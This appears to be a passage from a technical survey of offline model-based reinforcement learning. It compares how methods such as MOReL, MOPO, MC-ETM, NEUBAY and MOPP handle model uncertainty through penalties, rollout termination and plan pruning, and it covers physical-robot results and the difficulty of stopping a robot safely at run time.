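| truncate | 2.71 + 7.29 = 10 | −2.71 − 7.29 = −10 |
| real value | 10 | −10 |

Termination is pessimistic only if the missing rewards would have added up to a positive value. When each step has a reward of -1, termination makes the rollout look 7.29 better than it is, so training would steer the policy towards states where the models disagree. This can happen on AntMaze, a standard benchmark, where Ni and colleagues subtract 1 from every reward, so the robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal. Terminating uncertain rollouts there would make entering an uncertain state almost as good as reaching the goal.

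Truncation gives the real value in both columns, but only because the Q-function is accurate. If the Q-function valued the last state at 20 instead of 10, the estimated value of the rollout in the first column would be 17.29. Truncation therefore avoids pessimism by using the Q-function's estimate at the end of the rollout, where edge-of-reach states make it least reliable.

Papers use the word "truncation" for all three rules, so the name of a method doesn't reveal whether it is pessimistic.

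### Termination with an energy-based model

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call their rule truncation, but it sets the future value to zero. It also uses a different signal from disagreement. Their model, MC-ETM, assigns an energy E(s, a, s′) to each possible next state, with low energy for plausible ones:

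P̂(s′ | s, a) is proportional to exp(−E(s, a, s′))

Such a model can represent sudden changes in outcome, like a foot either hitting or missing a step, where an ordinary network tends to average the two outcomes and predict something impossible.

Training lowers the energy of the recorded next state relative to 20 false ones. To make the false states, Fang and colleagues compress the true next state to 5 numbers for Hopper, or 10 for the other two robots, and perturb the compressed version. They then move the result towards states to which the model currently assigns low energy. These false states are hard to distinguish from real ones, so the model learns a tighter boundary around the data than it would from random noise, which is too easy to reject.

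To predict a transition, the program searches for a next state with low energy. If the lowest energy it finds is above a threshold δ, it counts the state-action pair as unknown and ends the rollout. In a test on HalfCheetah medium, energy had a linear correlation of 0.79 with prediction error. However, the unfamiliar samples in that test were made by adding noise to recorded ones, and they may be easier to detect than the errors a policy would exploit.

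The threshold has a weak theoretical basis. Adding 10 to the energy of every next state for one state-action pair leaves the training loss unchanged, because the loss compares only next states for the same pair. But the threshold compares energies across pairs, so it works only if the network happens to generalise helpfully. Fang and colleagues chose thresholds ranging from −10 to 5 across the 12 D4RL datasets.

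They show that this rule is equivalent to planning in a pessimistic MDP like MOReL's, except that the absorbing state gives a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. They also state that ending rollouts this way can never raise a policy's value, but their assumptions allow negative rewards, and the last column of the table above is a counterexample. The proof of their main performance bound avoids the problem by deducting the largest possible return at every unknown pair, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

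In practice, the program never lets the estimated value of a next state fall below zero, so termination can't look better than continuing. This suits robots that earn rewards for moving forward. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the same rule would set the estimated value of every next state to zero.

MC-ETM also subtracts a penalty based on how much five energy models disagree about the value of the next state, as MOBILE does with ordinary models. An experiment on the three medium datasets separates the effects of the two safeguards.

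| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 107.0 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| no termination | 93.5 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| no penalty | 69.3 | 66.0 | 54.9 |

Removing termination lowers scores by about 7 points on average, and removing the penalty lowers them by about 29. One likely reason is that the rollouts last at most five steps. A rollout that reaches this limit without crossing the threshold ends with an ordinary Q-value estimate, which termination does not correct. Rollouts would probably have to be much longer for termination to replace the penalty.

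### Averaging over models

Ni and colleagues use long rollouts and no penalty. They also change the goal of training. Let J(π, m) be the return of policy π in model m. A pessimistic method looks for the policy with the best worst case over all models that fit the data:

maximise over π: min over m of J(π, m)

The Bayesian alternative treats the true environment as one of these models, with a probability for each, and maximises the average:

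maximise over π: average over m of J(π, m)

Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), approximates this average with 100 networks that all count equally.

The average is most useful if the policy can remember what has happened. Suppose an agent gets 100 turns on two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays 1 half the time. It has no data on machine B, which pays 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, each equally likely. A pessimistic agent assumes 0.1 and always plays A, for an expected total of 50. An agent that averages over the two possibilities but has no memory also expects 50, because B pays 0.5 on average.

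An agent with memory can try B ten times and then keep the better machine. If B is good, the agent earns about 90, which is about 40 more than it would earn without trying B. If B is bad, the agent earns about 1 from the ten trials and 45 from the remaining turns, which is about 4 less than it would earn without trying B. The average over the two cases is 68.

Ni and colleagues ran a similar experiment with data from only one of two machines. Their networks disagreed about ten times as much about the untried machine as about the recorded one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always chose the recorded machine. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than this penalized agent when the untried machine was worse than the recorded one, and much better when the untried machine was clearly better. They also prove that the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case one on some datasets,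 but the theorem doesn't establish how common such datasets are.

In the robot tasks, NEUBAY's policy takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards as input. This history provides evidence about which model is generating the data, so NEUBAY keeps the same model for an entire rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. The policy's weights stay fixed after training, so any adaptation comes from its memory.

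### Why long rollouts can replace the penalty

NEUBAY measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the 100 mean predictions. A rollout starts from any recorded state and its history, and continues until disagreement exceeds its highest value in the dataset, the episode reaches its time limit, or the robot falls. Only a fall sets the future value to zero. Like MOPO, NEUBAY detects falls with the simulator's own rule.

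After H steps, the target for the first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_H + γ^H · Q(last state)

With γ = 0.99, the weight of the last Q-value falls to 0.53 after 64 steps and to less than 0.01 after 512. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. These long rollouts make the targets depend much less on the Q-function and more on the model's predicted rewards.

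Longer rollouts move the risk of error from the Q-function to the model. The error formula that Ni and colleagues extended to policies with memory compares the value estimate only with the policy's value in the learned model. It doesn't cover the difference between that model and the real environment, so a long rollout in a wrong model can still lead to a bad policy.

To keep the model usable for hundreds of steps, the method adds layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the distance from the starting state grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, predicted states exploded after about 10 steps in models without normalisation. Predictions that stay within bounds can still be wrong. In the same test, disagreement between models with normalisation had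 a rank correlation of 0.80 with accumulated error, which supports using disagreement to decide where to stop.

### What each part contributes

The table shows average scores after changing one part of NEUBAY at a time. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The Adroit and AntMaze columns omit tasks on which the method scores about zero.

| Version | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Adroit | AntMaze |
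|---|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| threshold at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| weak penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| strong penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| no memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

On locomotion tasks, the threshold matters most. Memory matters little there, since removing it lowers the score by 4.3 points on D4RL and raises it by 2.1 on NeoRL. The method's success on these tasks therefore seems to come mostly from long rollouts rather than adaptation. On AntMaze, however, the score falls almost to zero without memory.

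The comparison is somewhat biased toward the full method, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for it and kept them for most of the variants. A version with a penalty might do better if it were retuned.

NEUBAY removes the deliberate penalty for uncertainty but keeps some other sources of caution. It trains ten Q-functions and uses the lower of two randomly chosen ones in each target, which can make value estimates slightly too low. Ni and colleagues don't count this as pessimism because online methods use it too, and they report that it plays a secondary role. They also train on a mixture of real and simulated data, and find that a large share of real data limits how much the policy relies on the model.

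### How the methods compare now

The table gives average D4RL scores for each kind of dataset, calculated from the results in Ni et al. and Fang et al. Each of the four middle columns shows the average over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

| Method | Main safeguard | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | predicted standard deviation | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
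| EDAC | lowest of several Q-functions | 23.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | spread of targets | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | long rollouts, no penalty | 31.9 | 94.0 | 79.7 | 115.0 | 80.1 |
| MC-ETM | termination and spread of values | 30.7 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 111.3 | 80.8 |
| VIPO | spread of targets, improved model | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

A method without an uncertainty penalty can therefore match most pessimistic methods on this benchmark. NEUBAY falls behind only on the medium datasets, almost entirely because of Hopper medium, where it scores 54.2 and MOBILE scores 106.6. With MOBILE's score on that dataset, NEUBAY would average 84.5, the highest in the table.

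MC-ETM leads MOBILE by 0.8 points, which is too little to establish an improvement, since Fang and colleagues took MOBILE's scores from the MOBILE paper. Their preprint is also unfinished, and its conclusion has a placeholder where the size of the improvement should be.

NEUBAY does worse on the other benchmarks. It averages 64.7 on NeoRL, compared with 73.3 for VIPO. Across all six Adroit datasets, it averages 21.1, compared with 28.1 for MoMo, the best pessimistic method with a dynamics model. Across all six AntMaze datasets, it averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for LEQ.

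NEUBAY has the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only 3 of these leads are statistically significant. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset based on the policy's real performance, as the developers of the competing methods commonly did.

### The case for pessimism

NEUBAY's clearest weakness is on narrow datasets. Ni and colleagues divided the 33 datasets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour.

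| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| low quality | 11 | 5 |
| medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

A penalty helps on some narrow datasets. It nearly doubled the score on Hopper medium and raised the score on a small set of human demonstrations of handling a pen from 20.8 to 35.9. But the two gains needed different values of λ, and some narrow datasets stayed well below the best methods even with a penalty. In AntMaze, every penalty tested made the results much worse, and strong penalties significantly hurt 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. Nobody has shown how to tell, without trying the policy, which narrow datasets benefit from pessimism.

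Pessimism is also compatible with long rollouts. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates entire episodes and penalises uncertainty. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong, and very long rollouts could hurt it when the penalty was weak.

Another objection is that the Bayesian argument averages over every environment that fits the data, and 100 networks trained on the same data are a poor substitute. They can share errors, and if the real robot behaves like none of them, the policy can't use its memory to identify the right model. The drop from 80.1 to 65.9 with five models shows that ensemble size matters, but not whether 100 models are enough.

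Rare possibilities are especially easy to miss. Even if the 100 models were independent samples of all plausible environments, a 1-in-1,000 possibility would be missing from all of them about 90% of the time. A method that takes the worst case over the same 100 models would then miss it too. MOReL's halt has an advantage because it requires only that the models disagree, not that any of them predict the disaster.

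Maximizing the average return can also be the wrong goal. Suppose that in 99 of 100 models a shortcut raises the return by 1, but in the last it breaks the robot and lowers the return by 50. The average gain is 0.49, so a Bayesian policy takes the shortcut. Memory doesn't help, because the policy can't tell that it is in the bad model until the robot breaks. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical, but they didn't test this. In their robot tasks, a fall loses only the reward from the rest of the episode, so the scores are weak evidence about settings where one failure outweighs many successes.

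Their results contain a related warning. The table shows average scores with standard deviations across training runs for the three D4RL datasets where NEUBAY varied most.

| Dataset | NEUBAY | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 24.5 ± 28.5 | 31.9 ± 0.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 106.4 ± 23.0 | 87.7 ± 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 99.3 ± 19.3 | 89.9 ± 1.5 |

NEUBAY has the higher average on both Walker2d datasets, but a user who trains only one policy is more likely to get a poor one. LEQ is pessimistic and still has a standard deviation of 26.9 on Walker2d medium, so pessimism doesn't guarantee consistency either.

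Users who don't know how much caution they will need could postpone the decision. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* argues against fixing a single λ before deployment, because finding the right value for a new task requires training and testing again for each candidate. Its method keeps the whole set of policies, with their different levels of caution, and learns which to use in each state. However, it learns this by acting in the real environment, which may be unacceptable where a single failure would have severe consequences.

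## Does the trained policy stop when it meets an unknown state?

The trained policy does not stop in an unknown state, because MOReL's halt and MOPO's penalty exist only in the learned model during training. Training produces a network that takes in a state and returns an action. This network doesn't contain the dynamics models, so it can't use their disagreement to detect an unknown state and then stop or ask for help. It has only learned to avoid states that looked unknown during training.

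In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, the walking robots' policies receive the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed, the positions and speeds of the joints, and the previous action. They receive no measure of uncertainty.

### After a push

Suppose a push moves a robot into a state unlike any in its training data. The robot can step back into the known region, where it earns 1 per step, or go further into the unknown region, where it earns nothing. Both actions count as unknown, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

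| Training rule | Value of stepping back | Value of going on |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL, κ = 1 | −9 | −9 |
| MOPO, penalty of 5 per unknown step | 4 | −50 |

In MOReL's pessimistic MDP, both actions in this state lead to HALT, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer the one that leads back to safety. The policy can learn a way back only if some action in that state counts as known. MOPO's penalty favours stepping back, because each further unknown step adds another penalty of 5. But the policy learns this only if rollouts reach the state, and MOPO's D4RL rollouts end at most five steps from a recorded state. The model may also be wrong about where the step back leads.

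A harder push puts the robot in a state unlike any in training, so the policy has to extrapolate from more familiar states. Its action may still be good, but neither method gives a reason to expect that. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar situations, a policy may "behave unpredictably when given a scenario it has not encountered". They wrote in 2020 that offline reinforcement learning needed much more work before it was robust enough for safety-critical uses.

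### Planning with the ensemble at run time

Some methods plan with the dynamics models after training instead of running a finished policy. At every step, the program simulates several possible futures, carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. This approach, called model-predictive control, lets a user change the reward or add a constraint without training a new policy.

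Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, use MOReL's disagreement measure to reject unreliable plans. Their planner, MOPP, repeats five steps:

1. Starting from the current real state, simulate 100 or 1,000 candidate trajectories, each 2 to 10 steps long. To choose each action, sample several from a more varied version of an imitation policy and take the one with the highest estimated value.
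2. At every simulated step, compute the largest squared difference between the predictions of three dynamics models.
3. Discard any trajectory in which this disagreement reaches a threshold L at even one step.
4. Average the first actions of the remaining trajectories, giving trajectory n a weight proportional to exp(κR_n). Here R_n is its predicted return, and κ controls how strongly the average favours high returns (it is unrelated to MOReL's halt penalty).
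5. Carry out the averaged action and observe the real next state.

Pruning can leave too few trajectories, so MOPP always keeps at least 20% of the original set. If fewer pass the test, it adds back the rejected trajectories with the lowest total disagreement until it reaches that minimum.

Suppose MOPP has ten two-step candidate plans and a threshold of 1. In a familiar state, four plans might pass, and the planner averages those four. In an unfamiliar state, all ten might fail. The planner then acts on the average of the two plans with the lowest totals, perhaps 2.6 and 3.0. MOPP therefore never stops, even when every plan fails its test.

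This may happen fairly often. Zhan and colleagues set L at the 85th percentile of disagreement on the dataset, so 15% of the recorded state-action pairs exceed it. If disagreement were independent from step to step, a candidate that looked just like the data would pass four steps 52% of the time and ten steps 20% of the time. But neighbouring steps probably have similar disagreement, so more candidates would pass.

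For NEUBAY, the long-rollout method from the previous chapter, even a threshold at the 90th percentile ruined performance on many datasets. MOPP can use a stricter threshold because it learns its value function from recorded transitions rather than from rollouts that the threshold has cut short.

### How well does pruning work?

The table gives average D4RL scores over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, calculated from Zhan and colleagues' results. MBOP is an earlier offline planner that stays closer to recorded behaviour and doesn't prune. The MOPO scores are from 2020.

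| Dataset | Imitation policy used by MOPP | MBOP | MOPP | MOPO (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4.9 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| medium | 27.4 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| medium-replay | 24.6 | 21.5 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| medium-expert | 31.8 | 77.1 | 98.2 | 43.9 |

MOPP more than doubled the average score of its imitation policy and beat MBOP on 10 of the 12 datasets. It did best on narrow data from competent policies, where MOPO did badly. On the Adroit robot-hand tasks, MOPP had the highest score of six methods on 9 of 12 datasets, while MOPO stayed below 5 on all of them. These comparisons are now outdated, since MOPO's later D4RL average is well above MOPP's 47.9.

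The scores also don't isolate the effect of pruning, because MOPP differs from MBOP in its models and in how it samples actions. In the only direct test, on Walker2d medium-expert, pruning improved performance and made it more consistent when actions varied moderately. When actions varied widely, most candidates were bad and a warning would have mattered most, but pruning no longer helped. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the 20% minimum, which forces the planner to keep bad trajectories.

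In the same experiment, a threshold of 2 did better than a strict 0.1 or a lenient 10. The percentile rule had set the threshold L at 7 for the benchmark run on this dataset, so a threshold chosen from the data alone is not necessarily the best.

Pruning can also enforce rules unrelated to model error. Zhan and colleagues limited HalfCheetah's speed to 10 metres per second by adding a large amount to the disagreement of any trajectory that exceeded it. This greatly reduced violations with little loss of performance. But they point out that the 20% minimum can let unsafe trajectories through if most candidates break the limit.

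Planning at every step is slow. On a processor without a graphics card, MOPP made 1.5 to 2.7 decisions per second for Walker2d and 2.4 to 4.2 for Hopper, depending on how far ahead it planned. Zhan and colleagues consider this fast enough for many robotic and industrial tasks. The walking robots in the next part of this chapter need 50 decisions per second, so MOPP would have to be much faster to control them. All of MOPP's tests were in simulation.

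*Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) describes run-time planning on a physical robot. The model first learns from a fixed dataset, then improves on new data collected by planning with it. The new data can correct the model's mistakes, but collecting it means the method is no longer purely offline.

### Results on physical robots

The best hardware evidence for an uncertainty penalty comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which tested policies on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid. The researchers believe this was the first time a policy trained this way had been run on a full-scale physical task.

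The disagreement penalty applies only while the policy trains. The learned model simulates 4,096 robots in parallel, and disagreement within the ensemble lowers their rewards. The trained policy then controls the robot without the ensemble.

The training data combine simulated and real transitions. The table shows normalised performance on the physical ANYmal D.

| Policy | Real-world performance |
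|---|---|
| trained on 1 million simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| trained on 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| trained on 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| trained on 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| trained online in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The policy trained on the best mixture clearly beats the policy that collected the data, and slightly beats one trained by trial and error in a conventional simulator. But four fifths of that mixture is simulated, so the result doesn't show that real recordings alone are enough. The paper also reports about 200,000 transitions of real data in total, or roughly an hour, which is hard to reconcile with the two mixtures that contain more.

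Adding 200,000 real transitions improved performance, but with larger shares of real data, performance fell and failures became more frequent. The researchers attribute the decline to the scarcity of risky events, such as falls, in the real recordings, which keeps the model from learning what leads to them. A disagreement penalty should keep the policy away from events missing from the data, but here it did not make up for their absence. The real recordings also lack labels for which parts of the robot touch the ground, which the program needs to compute rewards accurately.

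The strength of the penalty had much the same effect on hardware as in simulation. Both robots walked stably with λ at 1, were unsteady and often collided with things at 0.2, and barely moved at 2. The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred or give hardware scores for the humanoid.

None of the hardware tests switched the penalty off completely. In simulation, the same training method without a penalty led to collisions and falls on both legged robots. On the simpler task of reaching for a target with a robot arm, omitting the penalty did less harm when the data covered the task well.

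### Treatment planning

MOPO has also been proposed for use in medicine. Shiranthika's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2021), combines it with conservative Q-learning to recommend chemotherapy doses for colon cancer. The program learns from hospital records and is intended to support junior oncologists. A separate part of the thesis trains a simpler method on simulated patients.

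The evaluation compares recommended doses with the doses patients received over six treatment cycles. This can show whether the recommendations resemble the doctors' decisions, but not whether they are better, because nobody knows how a patient would have responded to a different dose. Yu and colleagues used a simulated HIV treatment task.

The missing detector is also a bigger problem in medical use. A MOPO policy recommends a dose without indicating how reliable the model was for similar patients. A doctor would need that information to decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the program could provide it only by keeping the ensemble and running it for each patient.

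### What would a run-time stop require?

In the learned model, halting only means moving the policy to an artificial state that a physical robot doesn't have. Cutting power to a robot's motors in mid-stride makes it fall, and in medicine, withholding a drug is itself a treatment decision. Stopping a real system therefore requires a fallback action that is safe in situations where the model is unreliable.

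The robotic world model project used a fallback of this kind while collecting data, but without using model disagreement. The program drew a random speed command and estimated where it would take the robot. If that position was outside a safe rectangle, the program drew another command, and after a fixed number of failed attempts it commanded the robot to walk back towards the centre. This works because position is easy to predict and the robot already had a controller that could walk. In an unfamiliar fall or collision, the outcome may be hard to predict and the robot may have no controller that can recover.

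The warning also has to come early enough. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second and takes half a second to stop safely needs a warning 25 steps ahead. Disagreement about the next step can come too late. Disagreement over many steps can warn earlier, but Singh found that, on this robot's model, the factor between disagreement and error grows with the number of predicted steps.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a run-time filter that more directly addresses when to intervene. The filter monitors a separate ensemble that predicts a world model's compressed features, and it sets the threshold for unfamiliar situations by conformal prediction. It also uses reachability analysis to determine from which states the system can still avoid failure, so it can override the task policy while recovery is still possible.

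Any such threshold produces false alarms, and a faster controller produces more of them per hour. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second makes 180,000 per hour. If disagreement in normal operation had the same distribution as in the dataset, a threshold at the 99th percentile would cause about 1,800 false alarms per hour. Setting the threshold at the highest disagreement in 200,000 recorded transitions would reduce this to roughly one every 67 minutes. Reducing it to one per month of continuous operation would take about 130 million recorded transitions. Requiring several high readings in a row could also reduce false alarms, but would delay the warning.

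These figures assume that the robot's normal operation resembles the data, but training is meant to produce a policy that behaves differently from the one that collected the data. The new policy may visit states with higher disagreement, which would cause more false alarms, or it may have learned from the penalty to stay where disagreement is low. The user would have to run the policy to find out, preferably under supervision.

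Unlike offline training, a run-time monitor can observe the result of each action the policy takes and compare it with the predicted next state. This could reveal a heavier load or a worn motor. Disagreement may miss such changes because the networks all learned from the robot's earlier behaviour and can agree on an outdated prediction. But the warning comes only after the robot has acted, so the comparison can't replace a signal that works in advance.

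Neither Zhan and colleagues nor the robotic world model paper measured how many real failures a disagreement threshold would catch during operation or how many false alarms it would raise.
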